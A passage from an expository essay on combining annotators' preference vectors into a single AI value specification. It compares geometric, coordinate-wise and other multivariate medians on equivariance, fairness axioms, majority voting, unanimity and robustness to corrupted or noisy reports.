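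Other affine-equivariant medians avoid standardising. A point's depth is the smallest number of reports on either side of any straight line through it (or flat surface, with more than two features), and the Tukey median is the deepest point. With two features, the Oja median minimises the total area of the triangles it forms with every pair of reports. With more features, it minimises total volume instead. For the three annotators, every point in their triangle is an Oja median. Fischer and colleagues compare the breakdown points of these medians. In the table, k is the number of features.

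| Median | Affine equivariant | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise | No | 1/2 |
| Geometric | No | 1/2 |
| Tukey | Yes | 1/(k + 1) |
| Oja | Yes | 0 |

With 23 features, the Tukey median's breakdown point is about 4%. The Oja median is also slow to compute. With 100 annotators and only five features, evaluating a single candidate point requires calculating about 75 million volumes. Some affine-equivariant estimators are much more robust than the Tukey median. *Cellwise Outliers* (2026) reports that some withstand the replacement of almost half of the cases, but also that affine equivariance is incompatible with robustness against errors in single entries.

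For value specifications, it is more natural to scale the distance by the spread of the options than by the spread of the annotators. Let x and x′ be two options that the system might have to compare, and let S be the average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ over all such pairs. The score margin between the two options is a · (x − x′) under an annotator's vector a, and z · (x − x′) under the candidate z. The average squared difference between these margins is (a − z)ᵀ S (a − z), and its square root can serve as the distance.

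Because this distance depends only on scores, changing units, rotating axes or splitting features leaves it unchanged. The choice of unit then depends on facts about the answers being compared. If humour and caution vary independently, and answers typically differ twice as much in caution as in humour, the right multiplier for the caution weights is 2. The developers need to know which comparisons the system will face, and a new use for the system can change the median. Reducing manipulation is a separate reason to rescale and may require different multipliers.

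### Length and direction

A vector's ranking of the options depends only on its direction, because doubling every weight doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The geometric median also depends on the lengths of the annotators' vectors, and a fitted length partly reflects how consistently someone answered. Annotators with the vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) rank all answers identically, but in the model that Noothigattu and colleagues used, the first picks an answer that is one unit funnier 84% of the time and the second does so 99.9% of the time. The longer vector may reflect stronger feelings, closer attention, or too few answers to determine the length.

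The length of an annotator's vector can change which answer the geometric median favours. For annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), the geometric median is (0.577, 0.423), which favours an answer that is one unit funnier over one that is one unit more cautious. The second annotator cares only about humour. If they answered more consistently, so that their vector was (3, 0), the geometric median would be (1, 1.155), which favours the cautious answer. The weight on humour would rise by 0.423, but the weight on caution would rise by 0.732.

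Developers can prevent this by dividing each vector by its length before combining them. The vectors then all end on a circle, or on a sphere if there are more than two features. This treats everyone as caring equally strongly, so a nearly indifferent annotator, whose fitted direction may be mostly noise, gets as much influence as someone with firm views. The angles between the vectors still depend on the units used for the features.

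The majority argument for the median on a line does not carry over to a circle, which is also one-dimensional but has no order. Suppose three annotators' directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the candidates are at 20, 140 and 260 degrees, and each annotator prefers the candidate closest to their own direction. Two of the three annotators prefer 140 to 20, two prefer 260 to 140, and two prefer 20 to 260, so each candidate loses a majority vote to another. The ordinary geometric median of the three annotators' directions is the centre of the circle, (0, 0), which gives every option the same score.

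The distance between two directions can be the angle θ between them or the chord, the straight line between their points on the circle, which has length 2 sin(θ/2). Going from 60 to 180 degrees triples the angle but only doubles the chord, from 1 to 2. Chords therefore give large disagreements relatively less weight. For example, suppose five annotators' directions are at 0, 0, 60, 140 and 180 degrees:

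- The sum of angles is smallest at 60 degrees, where it is 320, compared with 380 at 0 degrees.
- The sum of chords is smallest at 0 degrees, where it is 4.88, compared with 5.02 at 60 degrees.
- The ordinary geometric median, which can lie inside the circle, points in a direction of about 41 degrees.
- The angular mean, which minimises the sum of squared angles, is at 76 degrees.

One reason to prefer angles is that they can measure how often annotators disagree. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two annotators whose directions are θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of comparisons. The direction with the smallest sum of angles to the annotators' directions then has the fewest total disagreements with the annotators, as the median does on a line.

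Real options are rarely spread so evenly, but developers can count disagreements directly on a sample of the pairs the system will face. Abia and colleagues propose a distance of this kind, which they call "minimal decision divergence". A plain count of disagreements doesn't depend on units, axes or lengths. But it is harder to minimise because it changes in jumps and can have false minima, so Weiszfeld's algorithm does not apply. Abia and colleagues recommend it mainly where the number of possible decisions is small.

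### The exponent as an ethical principle

Another line of work treats the choice of exponent as a choice between ethical principles. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, raise every person's gap on every feature to the same power p and minimise the sum. They call the result utilitarian at p = 1 and egalitarian at p = ∞, labels they take from earlier work on social choice.

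At p = 1 this gives the coordinate-wise median, and at p = 2 the mean. As p grows, the largest single gap dominates more. These three cases form the main diagonal of the table of nine combinations, and the geometric median lies off it. For every finite p the sum splits into a separate total for each feature, so the result doesn't depend on the units, though it does depend on the choice of axes except at p = 2.

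They tested the method on 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They took the share of a country's citizens who consider religion important as its degree of preference for religiosity over permissiveness. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, extended the analysis and obtained these combined preferences, where a figure above 0.5 favours religiosity:

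| p | Equal weight for each country | Weight by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the preferred value switches from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the result is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries, Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94, and neither the weights nor the other 32 countries affect it.

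The slight preference for religiosity at p = 1 with equal weights is an artefact. Seventeen countries are above 0.5 and 17 are below, and the two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51. Any number between these two minimises the total distance to the countries' values, so the software could equally have reported a slight preference for permissiveness.

The 2024 paper also uses a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and gave reasons. For each of 795 participants, the researchers estimated a table of zeros and ones recording which of five values the person considered relevant to each policy. At p = 1 the combined table contains only zeros, because no entry had majority support. Even leadership had only 45.2% support for the policy of letting the municipality take charge. At p = ∞ every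 entry is 0.5, because at least one participant had a zero there and at least one had a one.

Both extremes thus erase the information in the data, whereas the mean at p = 2 gives the share of participants who marked each entry. The geometric median would also keep some of this information. Unless it coincides with a single participant's table, it is a weighted average of all the tables with positive weights, so any entry that at least one participant marked stays above zero.

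Lera-Leri and colleagues present the choice of exponent p as a trade-off between the average person and the most distant one. When they combined the participants' rankings of the five values, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap from three ranks to two and raised the average gap by up to 8%. For the tables of zeros and ones, the same change halved the largest gap but raised the average gap sevenfold. They advise decision-makers to plot how the result changes with p before choosing a value for it.

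The label "utilitarian" fits p = 1 only if each person's welfare falls in proportion to the city-block distance between their vector and the combined one. With linear scores, a person's score for an option is a more direct measure of what that option is worth to them. The mean vector gives each option its average score, so the option it ranks first always has the highest total, which makes p = 2 the utilitarian choice.

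The difference can change a decision. For annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2), the coordinate-wise median is (1, 0), which favours an answer that is one unit funnier over one that is one unit more cautious, even though the cautious answer has a total score of 2 and the funnier one has a total of 1. Two of the three annotators also prefer the cautious answer, so the result at p = 1 is not the majority's choice, although Lera-Leri and colleagues describe it as the best outcome from the majority's point of view. The geometric median also favours the funnier answer here. A weakness of total scores is that they give more influence to annotators with longer vectors, so calling the mean utilitarian assumes that the lengths measure strength of preference on a common scale.

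The label "egalitarian" has a similar problem, because at p = ∞ the method minimises the largest gap on any single feature, which may not minimise the largest overall loss. For annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), it gives (0, 1), which is a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the two worst-off annotators. The point that minimises the largest Euclidean distance is (0, 0.75), which is 1.25 from all three.

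Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, would derive the exponent from people's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how strongly they prefer egalitarian to utilitarian aggregation. Combining these ratings also requires an exponent, so they combine them repeatedly, with p = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result barely changes. They then average the results and adopt the exponent whose result is closest to that average.

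As described, this procedure doesn't measure how egalitarian the group is, because a strongly egalitarian group and its utilitarian mirror image would get the same p. If everyone swapped their views on the two principles, an answer of 0.9 would become 0.1. Every intermediate result r would become 1 − r, as would the average, so the same exponent would still be the closest.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on data from the 2016 European Social Survey, with tradition and hedonism as the two values. As a stand-in for views on the principles, they used a question about whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards. The method chose p = 2.5. Of the methods compared, theirs gave the result closest to a country's own values for 10 of 23 countries, and a simpler baseline did so for 7. The baseline ignores views on principles and uses the exponent whose result is equally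 far from the results at the two extremes, here p = 2.2. The results differed little, with every method putting the preference for tradition over hedonism between 0.35 and 0.37. The baseline did better on seven of eight sets of synthetic views about the principles.

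## Whether the result can be justified as a compromise

Developers who use the geometric median should give annotators a reason to accept the result, especially those whose preferences are far from it. The simplest reason is that no other specification gives the group a smaller total loss, measured as the sum of Euclidean distances.

### Least total loss

This argument holds only if each annotator's loss is proportional to their distance from the specification and one unit of distance is an equal loss for everyone.

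It is hard to check whether losses are equal between people, because comparisons are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues show that unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its score advantage, pooled choice rates are not enough to determine which answer has the higher total value. Suppose a quarter of annotators choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time, and the rest choose it 35% of the time. A then wins half of the comparisons, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, these rates correspond to score gaps of 2.94 in A's favour and 0.62 in B's, so A is ahead by 0.27 on average. Fitting a separate vector to each annotator would make this difference detectable, but only if the vectors' lengths reliably measure strength of feeling.

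If loss is proportional to distance, minimizing the total can put all of the loss on the smaller of two camps. Suppose 51 annotators share one vector, 49 share another, and the two vectors are 10 units apart. The geometric median is the larger camp's vector, where the total loss is 490, compared with 500 at the halfway point. Choosing the median therefore leaves 49 people with a loss of 10 each to reduce the total by 2%. If losses instead grow with the square of distance, the total is 4,900 at the larger camp's vector and 2,499 at the mean, which is 4.9 units from that vector.

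The faster losses grow with distance, the more the best point favours whoever is furthest away. For the annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the best caution weight rises from the geometric median's 0.577 to 0.697 if losses grow with the cube of distance. It approaches the minimax point's 0.75 as the exponent increases further.

Linear scores give a reason to expect an annotator's loss to grow faster than the angle θ between the annotator's vector and the specification. Suppose every annotator's vector has length 1 and the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of comparisons on which the annotator and the specification disagree then grows in proportion to θ. The disagreements also become more serious, because at 10 degrees all the disputed comparisons are near-ties in the annotator's own view, while at 20 degrees some of them matter more.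 If the loss is the score that the annotator gives up, it is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which is 0.015 at 10 degrees and 0.060 at 20, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples the loss.

For vectors of length 1, cos θ is the dot product a · z of the annotator's vector and the specification's. The total loss is therefore smallest when z points in the same direction as the sum of the annotators' vectors, which is also the direction of their mean. If annotators mind every disagreement equally, however trivial, each one's loss is proportional to the angle. The specification with the least total loss is then the one with the smallest sum of angles, which isn't the ordinary geometric median either. The geometric median minimises total loss by definition if loss is Euclidean distance, but neither of these accounts of what annotators lose leads to that distance.

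### Equal pull

The geometric median can also be defended as the point where equal pulls towards each annotator's preference balance, a defence that doesn't depend on how much anyone minds the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one vote with a unit force". An ordinary election works similarly, since each ballot counts once however strongly the voter feels.

The principle does not single out the geometric median, because "unit force" depends on how one measures force. In an appendix, El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that minimising the total distance under one norm gives every voter a pull of length 1 under its dual norm. With city-block distance, which leads to the coordinate-wise median, every annotator can pull with full strength on every feature at once. With Euclidean distance, annotators must divide their pull between features, so someone who pulls with a force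 of 0.8 on humour has 0.6 left for caution. Both rules treat all annotators alike and satisfy the principle.

Dividing the pull can produce strange decisions. Suppose nine annotators have these (humour, caution) weights:

| Number of annotators | Vector |
|---|---|
| 4 | (10, 0.2) |
| 4 | (−10, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0, −1) |

At the ninth annotator's vector, (0, −1), the arrows of length 1 towards the other eight point almost sideways. Their sideways parts cancel, and their upward parts, 0.119 each, add up to 0.953. This is less than 1, so the ninth annotator's vector is the geometric median. When two answers are equally funny, the system will pick the less cautious one, although eight of the nine annotators prefer the other. With the mean, (0, 0.067), or the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0.2), it would pick the more cautious one.

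The two camps' pulls on humour cancel out, so the combined weight on humour is zero and the ninth annotator decides the weight on caution. A defender could reply that the eight chose to use their pull on humour, which matters far more to them, but they got nothing for it. With humour weights of 100 and −100, one annotator would decide the weight on caution against 80 others in the same way.

The 49 annotators in the smaller of two camps also pull with full force, but the result would be the same if they had never taken part. Annotators can reasonably claim some influence on what the system does, and equal force on a point in weight space doesn't guarantee that. *Individual proportionality* applies directly to decisions. It requires that a group agree with a share of the resulting pairwise rankings at least as large as its share of the population. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) reports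 that the angular mean satisfies a long-run version of this requirement. Equal force is easier to defend as a limit on the damage that one mistaken or dishonest report can do.

### Axioms that single out the geometric median

Axioms, general requirements that seem reasonable before anyone knows what they imply, can also support a rule. In *Spatial implementation*, Brady and Chambers (2015) show that when people prefer whichever point is nearer to their own, the geometric median is the smallest rule that satisfies a set of axioms. "Smallest" means that any other rule satisfying the axioms, including one that may return several points, must include the geometric median among the points it returns.

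A sharper result holds for exactly three people. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Brady and Chambers showed that the geometric median is then the only rule with three properties:

- **Anonymity**: it doesn't matter which person holds which position.
- **Neutrality**: shifting, rotating or reflecting all the positions together does the same to the result.
- **Maskin monotonicity**: if people's positions change, but nobody comes to prefer any new point to the chosen one, the choice stays the same.

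With Euclidean preferences, the points that someone prefers to the chosen point z fill a disc around their position, with z on its edge. If the person moves, their new disc fits inside the old one only if they moved straight towards z. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires that such moves not change the result. The mean violates this condition because it shifts when anyone moves, and the coordinate-wise median violates neutrality because it depends on the choice of axes.

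It is easiest to see why these axioms lead to the geometric median when the median lies inside the triangle formed by the three people's positions. The directions from the median to those positions are then 120 degrees apart. Three hypothetical people in the same directions, all equally far from the median and further out than any of the real people, would form an equilateral triangle centred on it. Rotating that triangle by 120 degrees about its centre only swaps the people, so by anonymity and neutrality a rule that picks a single point must pick the centre. If each person then moves straight inwards to the corresponding real position, monotonicity keeps the choice at the geometric median.

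With five people, arrows of equal length can cancel without forming a symmetrical pattern, so this argument no longer works. An annotation project with hundreds of participants can't rely on a uniqueness result for three people.

Even for three people, the axioms add little moral support. Maskin monotonicity makes the rule ignore how far away someone is in a given direction, which is the feature of equal pull that needed defending. Economists value the property mostly because a rule must have it for any voting procedure to produce the rule's choices in equilibrium. The assumption of Euclidean preferences also treats the units of the features as given.

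For larger groups, there is an axiomatic justification for minimising total distance when distance is the number of disagreements. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, study voters who each take a position on a set of connected issues. The median rule picks the consistent set of positions that differs from the voters' positions on the fewest issues on average. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, it is the only rule that satisfies three axioms. One of these is reinforcement, which requires that two groups that reach the same result separately also reach it together. The geometric median satisfies reinforcement too, because a point that minimises each group's total distance also minimises the sum. But Nehring and Pivato's theorem supports minimising the number of disagreements, as Abia and colleagues' "minimal decision divergence" does, not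 minimising Euclidean distance.

### The loss of majority support

On a line, the median beats every alternative in a majority vote, but in a plane the geometric median usually doesn't. Suppose three annotators at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) vote between specifications, and each prefers the nearer one. The geometric median is at about (0, 0.58), and it loses to (0, 0) by two votes to one.

| Specification | Distance to (−1, 0) | Distance to (1, 0) | Distance to (0, 2) |
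|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.577), the geometric median | 1.155 | 1.155 | 1.423 |
| (0, 0.4) | 1.077 | 1.077 | 1.600 |
| (0, 0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| (0.2, 0.3) | 1.237 | 0.854 | 1.712 |

The point (0, 0.4) beats the geometric median by two votes to one, and the same two annotators prefer (0, 0) to (0, 0.4). But (0, 0) loses to (0.2, 0.3), which is nearer to the second and third annotators, and (0.2, 0.3) loses to the geometric median, which is nearer to the first and third, so the votes form a cycle.

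*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains when this can be avoided. A median line has no more than half of the voters on either side. With an odd number of voters and Euclidean preferences, a point in the plane is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. Charles Plott found in 1967 that, when no two voters share a position, this requires one voter to be at the point itself and the others to form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. The arrows towards each pair then cancel, so the point is also the geometric median. The geometric median therefore wins the majority vote whenever some point can, but the slightest change in one person's position can break the symmetry.

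If no point is unbeaten, the cycles cover the whole space, as Richard McKelvey proved in two papers, in 1976 and 1979. He concluded in the first that someone who controls the agenda and knows how everyone will vote can lead the group from any point to any other through a series of majority votes, even to a point that everyone likes less than some alternative. With the three annotators, a single vote can move the group from the geometric median to such a point. The point (0, −0.5) is 1.118 from each of the first two annotators, so it beats the geometric median by two votes to one. It puts a negative weight on caution, which none of the three does, and all of them would prefer (0, 0).

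Miller thinks talk of "chaos" is exaggerated. He uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line, and shows that a point beats every other point that is more than two radii further from the yolk's centre than it is. For the three annotators, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with centre (0, 0.618) and radius 0.618. The geometric median is only 0.041 from the centre, so it can lose only to points within about 1.28 of the centre. Miller expects the yolk to be fairly small in larger groups, so moving far from the middle would take many votes.

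He also describes a procedure that favours the coordinate-wise median. If a group votes on one dimension at a time, it settles on the median of each, and no proposal that changes only one dimension can defeat the result. For the three annotators, that result is (0, 0). The proposal that beat it, (0.2, 0.3), changes both weights.

These votes are between vectors, though, and the points (0, 0.4) and (0, 0.577) rank all answers identically, so choosing between them would not change what the system does. If the annotators vote on pairs of answers instead, the geometric median agrees with the majority every time in this example. The first two annotators always cancel each other out, so the third, who wants the more cautious answer, decides the vote.

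In other groups, the geometric median goes against the majority on real decisions, as it did with the eight annotators who wanted more caution. Sometimes no vector could avoid this. For example, three annotators whose directions are 120 degrees apart can produce a majority cycle among answers, just as they can among specifications. A single vector's scores rank answers in a consistent order, so they must contradict at least one of those majorities.

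### What survives is unanimity

Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined specification prefers it too. The geometric median satisfies it under linear scores. It is a weighted average of the annotators' vectors, z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. The score difference between options x and y is therefore

z · (x − y) = w₁ a₁ · (x − y) + … + wₙ aₙ · (x − y).

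If every annotator's difference is positive, so is the sum. The same guarantee holds for the mean and for a geometric median computed after changing the units, because that median is still a weighted average when converted back.

Unlike the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median can favour an answer that every annotator likes less. Suppose the annotators' vectors are (1, −0.1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1, −0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 1), and one answer scores a unit higher than another on all three features. Each annotator prefers the first answer by 0.8. The coordinate-wise median is (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which scores the first answer 0.3 lower than the second. By symmetry, the geometric median equals the mean, about (0.267, 0.267, 0.267), which scores the first answer 0.8 higher.

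Pooled reward models can fail the same test. When each answer can be scored independently, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, which respects unanimity. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a wide family of fitting procedures, including Bradley–Terry, no longer guarantees this when the reward must be linear in the answers' features. Under the same constraint, the fitted ranking can also differ from the majority's, even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that a linear reward could reproduce.

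Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give an explanation with a single annotator. In a numerical example of their construction, the annotator's vector is (0.2, 1), and answers A, B and C have the features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.05, 0.05). The annotator ranks them A, C, B. A differs greatly from the other two answers on the first feature, so a vector of length 1 fits the three comparisons best when nearly all its weight is on that feature. The best-fitting vector is within two degrees of the first axis and ranks B above C, even though the only annotator prefers C.

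Without the fixed length, the fitted vector could grow longer and get all three comparisons right. But when annotators disagree, the fitting procedure also limits the length, because widening the score gap on a disputed comparison makes the fit worse for the annotators on the losing side. This limits the score differences the reward can produce, so it may not give a higher score to an option that everyone prefers if the two options' features differ only slightly.

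Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds for linear rewards when the comparison vectors have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, but majority agreement can fail even then.

The geometric median avoids the pooled fit, but each annotator's vector is also fitted, often to a handful of answers and with a limit on the vector's length. The example with one annotator applies to that step. The geometric median respects unanimity among the fitted vectors, which may not match unanimity among the annotators.

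Some people's rankings may not fit any vector. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three answers with a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four orders, such as those that put the middle answer first. They therefore allow a separate correction to each answer's score and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies both unanimity and majority agreement, setting aside some majority preferences when these form a cycle.

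A new answer has no correction, so a deployed system can use only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues offer a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of human preferences about deliberation, it produced 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, but it offers no guarantee. Ge and colleagues have a rule that does, provided that every annotator's ranking fits some vector. The rule fills the ranking from the top, trying answers in order of how many majority contests they win, and accepts one only if a linear reward can place it there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

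Unanimity is a weak requirement in a large group because, as Hollender and Kraiczy note, full agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. It matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With annotators, the geometric median's guarantee no longer holds once one person dissents, and the example of 80 against one shows that little of it may remain.

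### What people accept as a compromise

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people directly which compromises they find best. They compared the utilitarian sum, which adds up everyone's benefits, with the Nash product, which multiplies them and so penalises options that leave someone with almost nothing. In one scenario, three groups of 33 people would save the following amounts on an average medical visit:

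| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal is best by the sum and the third is best by the product. Other versions of the scenarios concerned waiting days, travel time or years of life. Participants saw the numbers alone or with charts, including one that showed the sum as an area and another that showed the product as a volume. Each of the four chart conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules gave different results.

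Without charts, participants chose the product's option in 54% of those answers and the sum's option in 17%. With charts, the product's share was between 67% and 76%, and it was high even when participants saw only the chart designed around the sum. The result without charts is less reliable, because when both rules favoured the same option, those participants chose it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group and sums with a penalty for inequality.

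Moore and colleagues' findings are relevant to the argument from least total loss, although they did not test the geometric median and their participants compared known benefits, not vectors of weights. If a group's loss is its shortfall from the best possible outcome, the option with the smallest total loss is also the one with the largest sum of benefits, which most participants rejected. The second proposal also resembles what the geometric median does with two camps, where the larger camp gets everything it wants.

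This doesn't show that people object to adding up losses. Moore and colleagues point out that maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the benefits. A participant who thinks the first $50 matters more than the next $50 could prefer the third proposal on purely utilitarian grounds. But on that reading too, losses grow faster than the shortfall, which counts against simply adding distances.

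Applying the Nash product to annotators' vectors would also require choosing how far a specification must be from an annotator's vector before it is worth nothing to them. If each of the three annotators gets a benefit of 2.5 minus their distance from the specification, the product is largest at a caution weight of 0.67. If the benefit is 10 minus the distance, the product is largest at 0.60, closer to the geometric median's 0.577.

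Moore and colleagues' participants were all adults in the United States, and they judged compromises between other people. The choice between sum and product also matters more often in some datasets than in others. In Moral Machine data, the two rules gave different results in 89 of 12,600 cases (0.7%). In Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists weighted values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas, they gave different results in 15% of cases.

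## Checking the result against careless, noisy and corrupted data

A compromise between annotators' vectors depends on how accurate those vectors are. Some annotators click without reading, software errors garble some files, and weights fitted to only a few answers are uncertain. With one feature, the median resists such problems as long as errors or attacks have corrupted fewer than half of the reports, but with several features, the geometric median keeps only part of this resistance.

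### The breakdown point is still one half

The breakdown point remains one half however many features there are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this by adapting an argument from Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw's *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* (1991), which derives breakdown points for several types of estimator.

The proof uses the balance of pulls. Let R be the radius of the smallest ball that is centred on the honest reports' own geometric median and contains all the honest reports. From a point far outside this ball, the honest reports all lie in nearly the same direction, so their arrows of length 1 add up to an arrow whose length is almost the number of honest reports. The corrupted reports' arrows add up to a length of at most the number of corrupted reports, wherever those reports are. If honest reports form a majority, the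 arrows can't cancel at a point too far from the ball, so the geometric median of all the reports can't be there.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the error. If a candidate is at distance D from the centre of the ball, every honest arrow is within an angle of arcsin(R/D) of the direction to the centre. With h honest and c corrupted reports, the honest arrows add up to at least h√(1 − R²/D²) towards the centre, and the corrupted ones can offset at most c. The arrows can cancel only if D is at most R/√(1 − (c/h)²). This limit is 1.006R when 10% of the reports are corrupted, 1.34R at 40% and 3.6R at 49%. At 50% there is no limit, because placing half of the reports at one distant point makes that point a geometric median.

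With one feature, an honest majority also keeps the median within the range of the honest reports. The geometric median loses this guarantee with several features. Suppose two honest annotators have (humour, caution) weights of (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a software error adds a third vector, (0, 200). The geometric median is (0, 0.577), so a single corrupted report creates a preference for caution that neither honest annotator holds. The coordinate-wise median stays at (0, 0).

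The error limit also becomes less useful as features are added, because R grows. If honest annotators' weights on each of 24 features have a standard deviation of 1, a typical annotator is about √24, or 4.9, from the centre. The limit is then at least that large, even when very few reports are corrupted.

### Why the error grows with the number of features

The actual error is smaller than this limit, but it also grows with the number of features. Suppose honest annotators' weights on d features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A share e of all reports is corrupted, and these lie far away in one direction, for example towards more caution. They pull the median that way with a total force of e, and it moves until the honest reports pull back with the same force.

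When the median has moved a distance t towards caution, the honest reports lie on average t behind it in that direction. But they are about √d away in total, because they also differ from it on all the other features. The backward part of an honest arrow is therefore only about t/√d on average. Honest reports make up a share 1 − e of the total, so the pulls balance when

(1 − e) · t/√d = e, or t = e/(1 − e) · √d.

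Corrupting 10% of the reports shifts the geometric median by 0.54 standard deviations with 24 features and 1.11 with 100. The approximation assumes many features, so with only one it gives 0.11, slightly below the exact shift of 0.14.

The difference arises because, with one feature, an honest report's arrow reverses completely when the median passes it. With many features the arrow turns only slightly, since most of its length points at right angles to the median's movement. If the honest median weight on caution is 0.4, corrupting a tenth of the reports can make that weight negative with 24 features, but not with one.

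Real weights are rarely independent and equally spread. If annotators disagree mainly about a few things, developers should replace √d with the typical distance of the honest reports from their median, which they can estimate from the data.

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) also found this growth in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, where they use the same balance of pulls to prove that the geometric median's error can be at least proportional to e√d. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) restates their result for finite samples. The coordinate-wise median's error can grow with the number of features too. With 10% corruption, the median moves by at most 0.14 on any one feature, but if the corrupted reports are extreme on all 24 features, these shifts combine into a distance of 0.68.

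The geometric median's advantage over the mean thus depends on where the corrupted reports are. In this table, 10% of the reports are corrupted and there are 24 features:

| Distance of corrupted reports from the honest centre | Shift of the mean | Shift of the geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.54 |

In the first row, the corrupted reports are no further out than typical honest ones, and the geometric median does slightly worse than the mean. The gap widens with more corruption. With 40% of the reports corrupted at that distance, the mean moves by about 2.0 and the geometric median by about 4.4.

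Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, saw this pattern in simulations with up to about 1,000 features. They placed a tight cluster of corrupted points about as far out as a typical honest point. The geometric median did considerably worse than the best robust methods, and at high levels of corruption it seemed to do worse than the plain mean. On clean data, it was about as accurate as the mean.

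### Better estimators and their costs

Some estimators avoid this growth. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain that looking for individual outliers can't work, because a corrupted report can be as far out as an honest one. But to move the mean a long way, many corrupted reports must err in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. If 10% of the reports are at the same point, √24 away, they raise that variance from 1 to about 3.

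A method called filtering checks for this extra variance by finding the direction in which the reports vary most. If the variance there is no greater than honest reports would produce, it returns the mean. Otherwise, it removes or down-weights the reports that are furthest out in that direction, and starts again. This affects some honest reports too, but a well-designed filter removes more corrupted reports than honest ones. If the honest reports roughly follow a normal distribution with known variance, the error is proportional to e√log(1/e), whatever the number of features. No method can do better than an error proportional to e, even with unlimited data, because corruption can make two slightly different honest populations look identical.

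Lai and colleagues instead reduce the weight of distant points and split the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. They take the mean in the low-variance half, where corruption can't have moved it far, and repeat the procedure in the high-variance half. For normally distributed honest data with equal variance in every direction, the error grows only with √log d. Their program took a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 points with 500 features.

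Computing time is therefore a minor concern. The number of reports matters more, since filtering needs a number proportional to d/e². For 24 features and 10% corruption, that is 2,400 times an unspecified constant. Anderson and Phillips tested filtering with too few points, using 500 points with 500 features and 10% corruption. The plain mean had an error of 2.47, while a standard filter had an error of 13.49 because, with so few points, even uncorrupted data vary a lot in some directions by chance, and the filter kept deleting uncorrupted points. After they changed the threshold to allow for this variation, the filter's error fell to 1.07, and it ran in 0.2 seconds.

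These methods also need an assumption about how honest reports vary. Measurement errors in a laboratory may follow a known distribution, but nobody knows in advance how much annotators' values differ. If the assumed variation is too small, the filter can wrongly classify real disagreement as corruption.

### Noise in the fitted vectors

Even without corrupted reports, the geometric median has some error because the annotators are a sample. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) shows that this error is at most roughly proportional to √(total variance / number of reports). With 24 features, each with variance 1, that square root is 0.49 for 100 annotators and 0.05 for 10,000. Recruiting more annotators does not reduce the shift of 0.54 that a corrupted tenth of them can cause.

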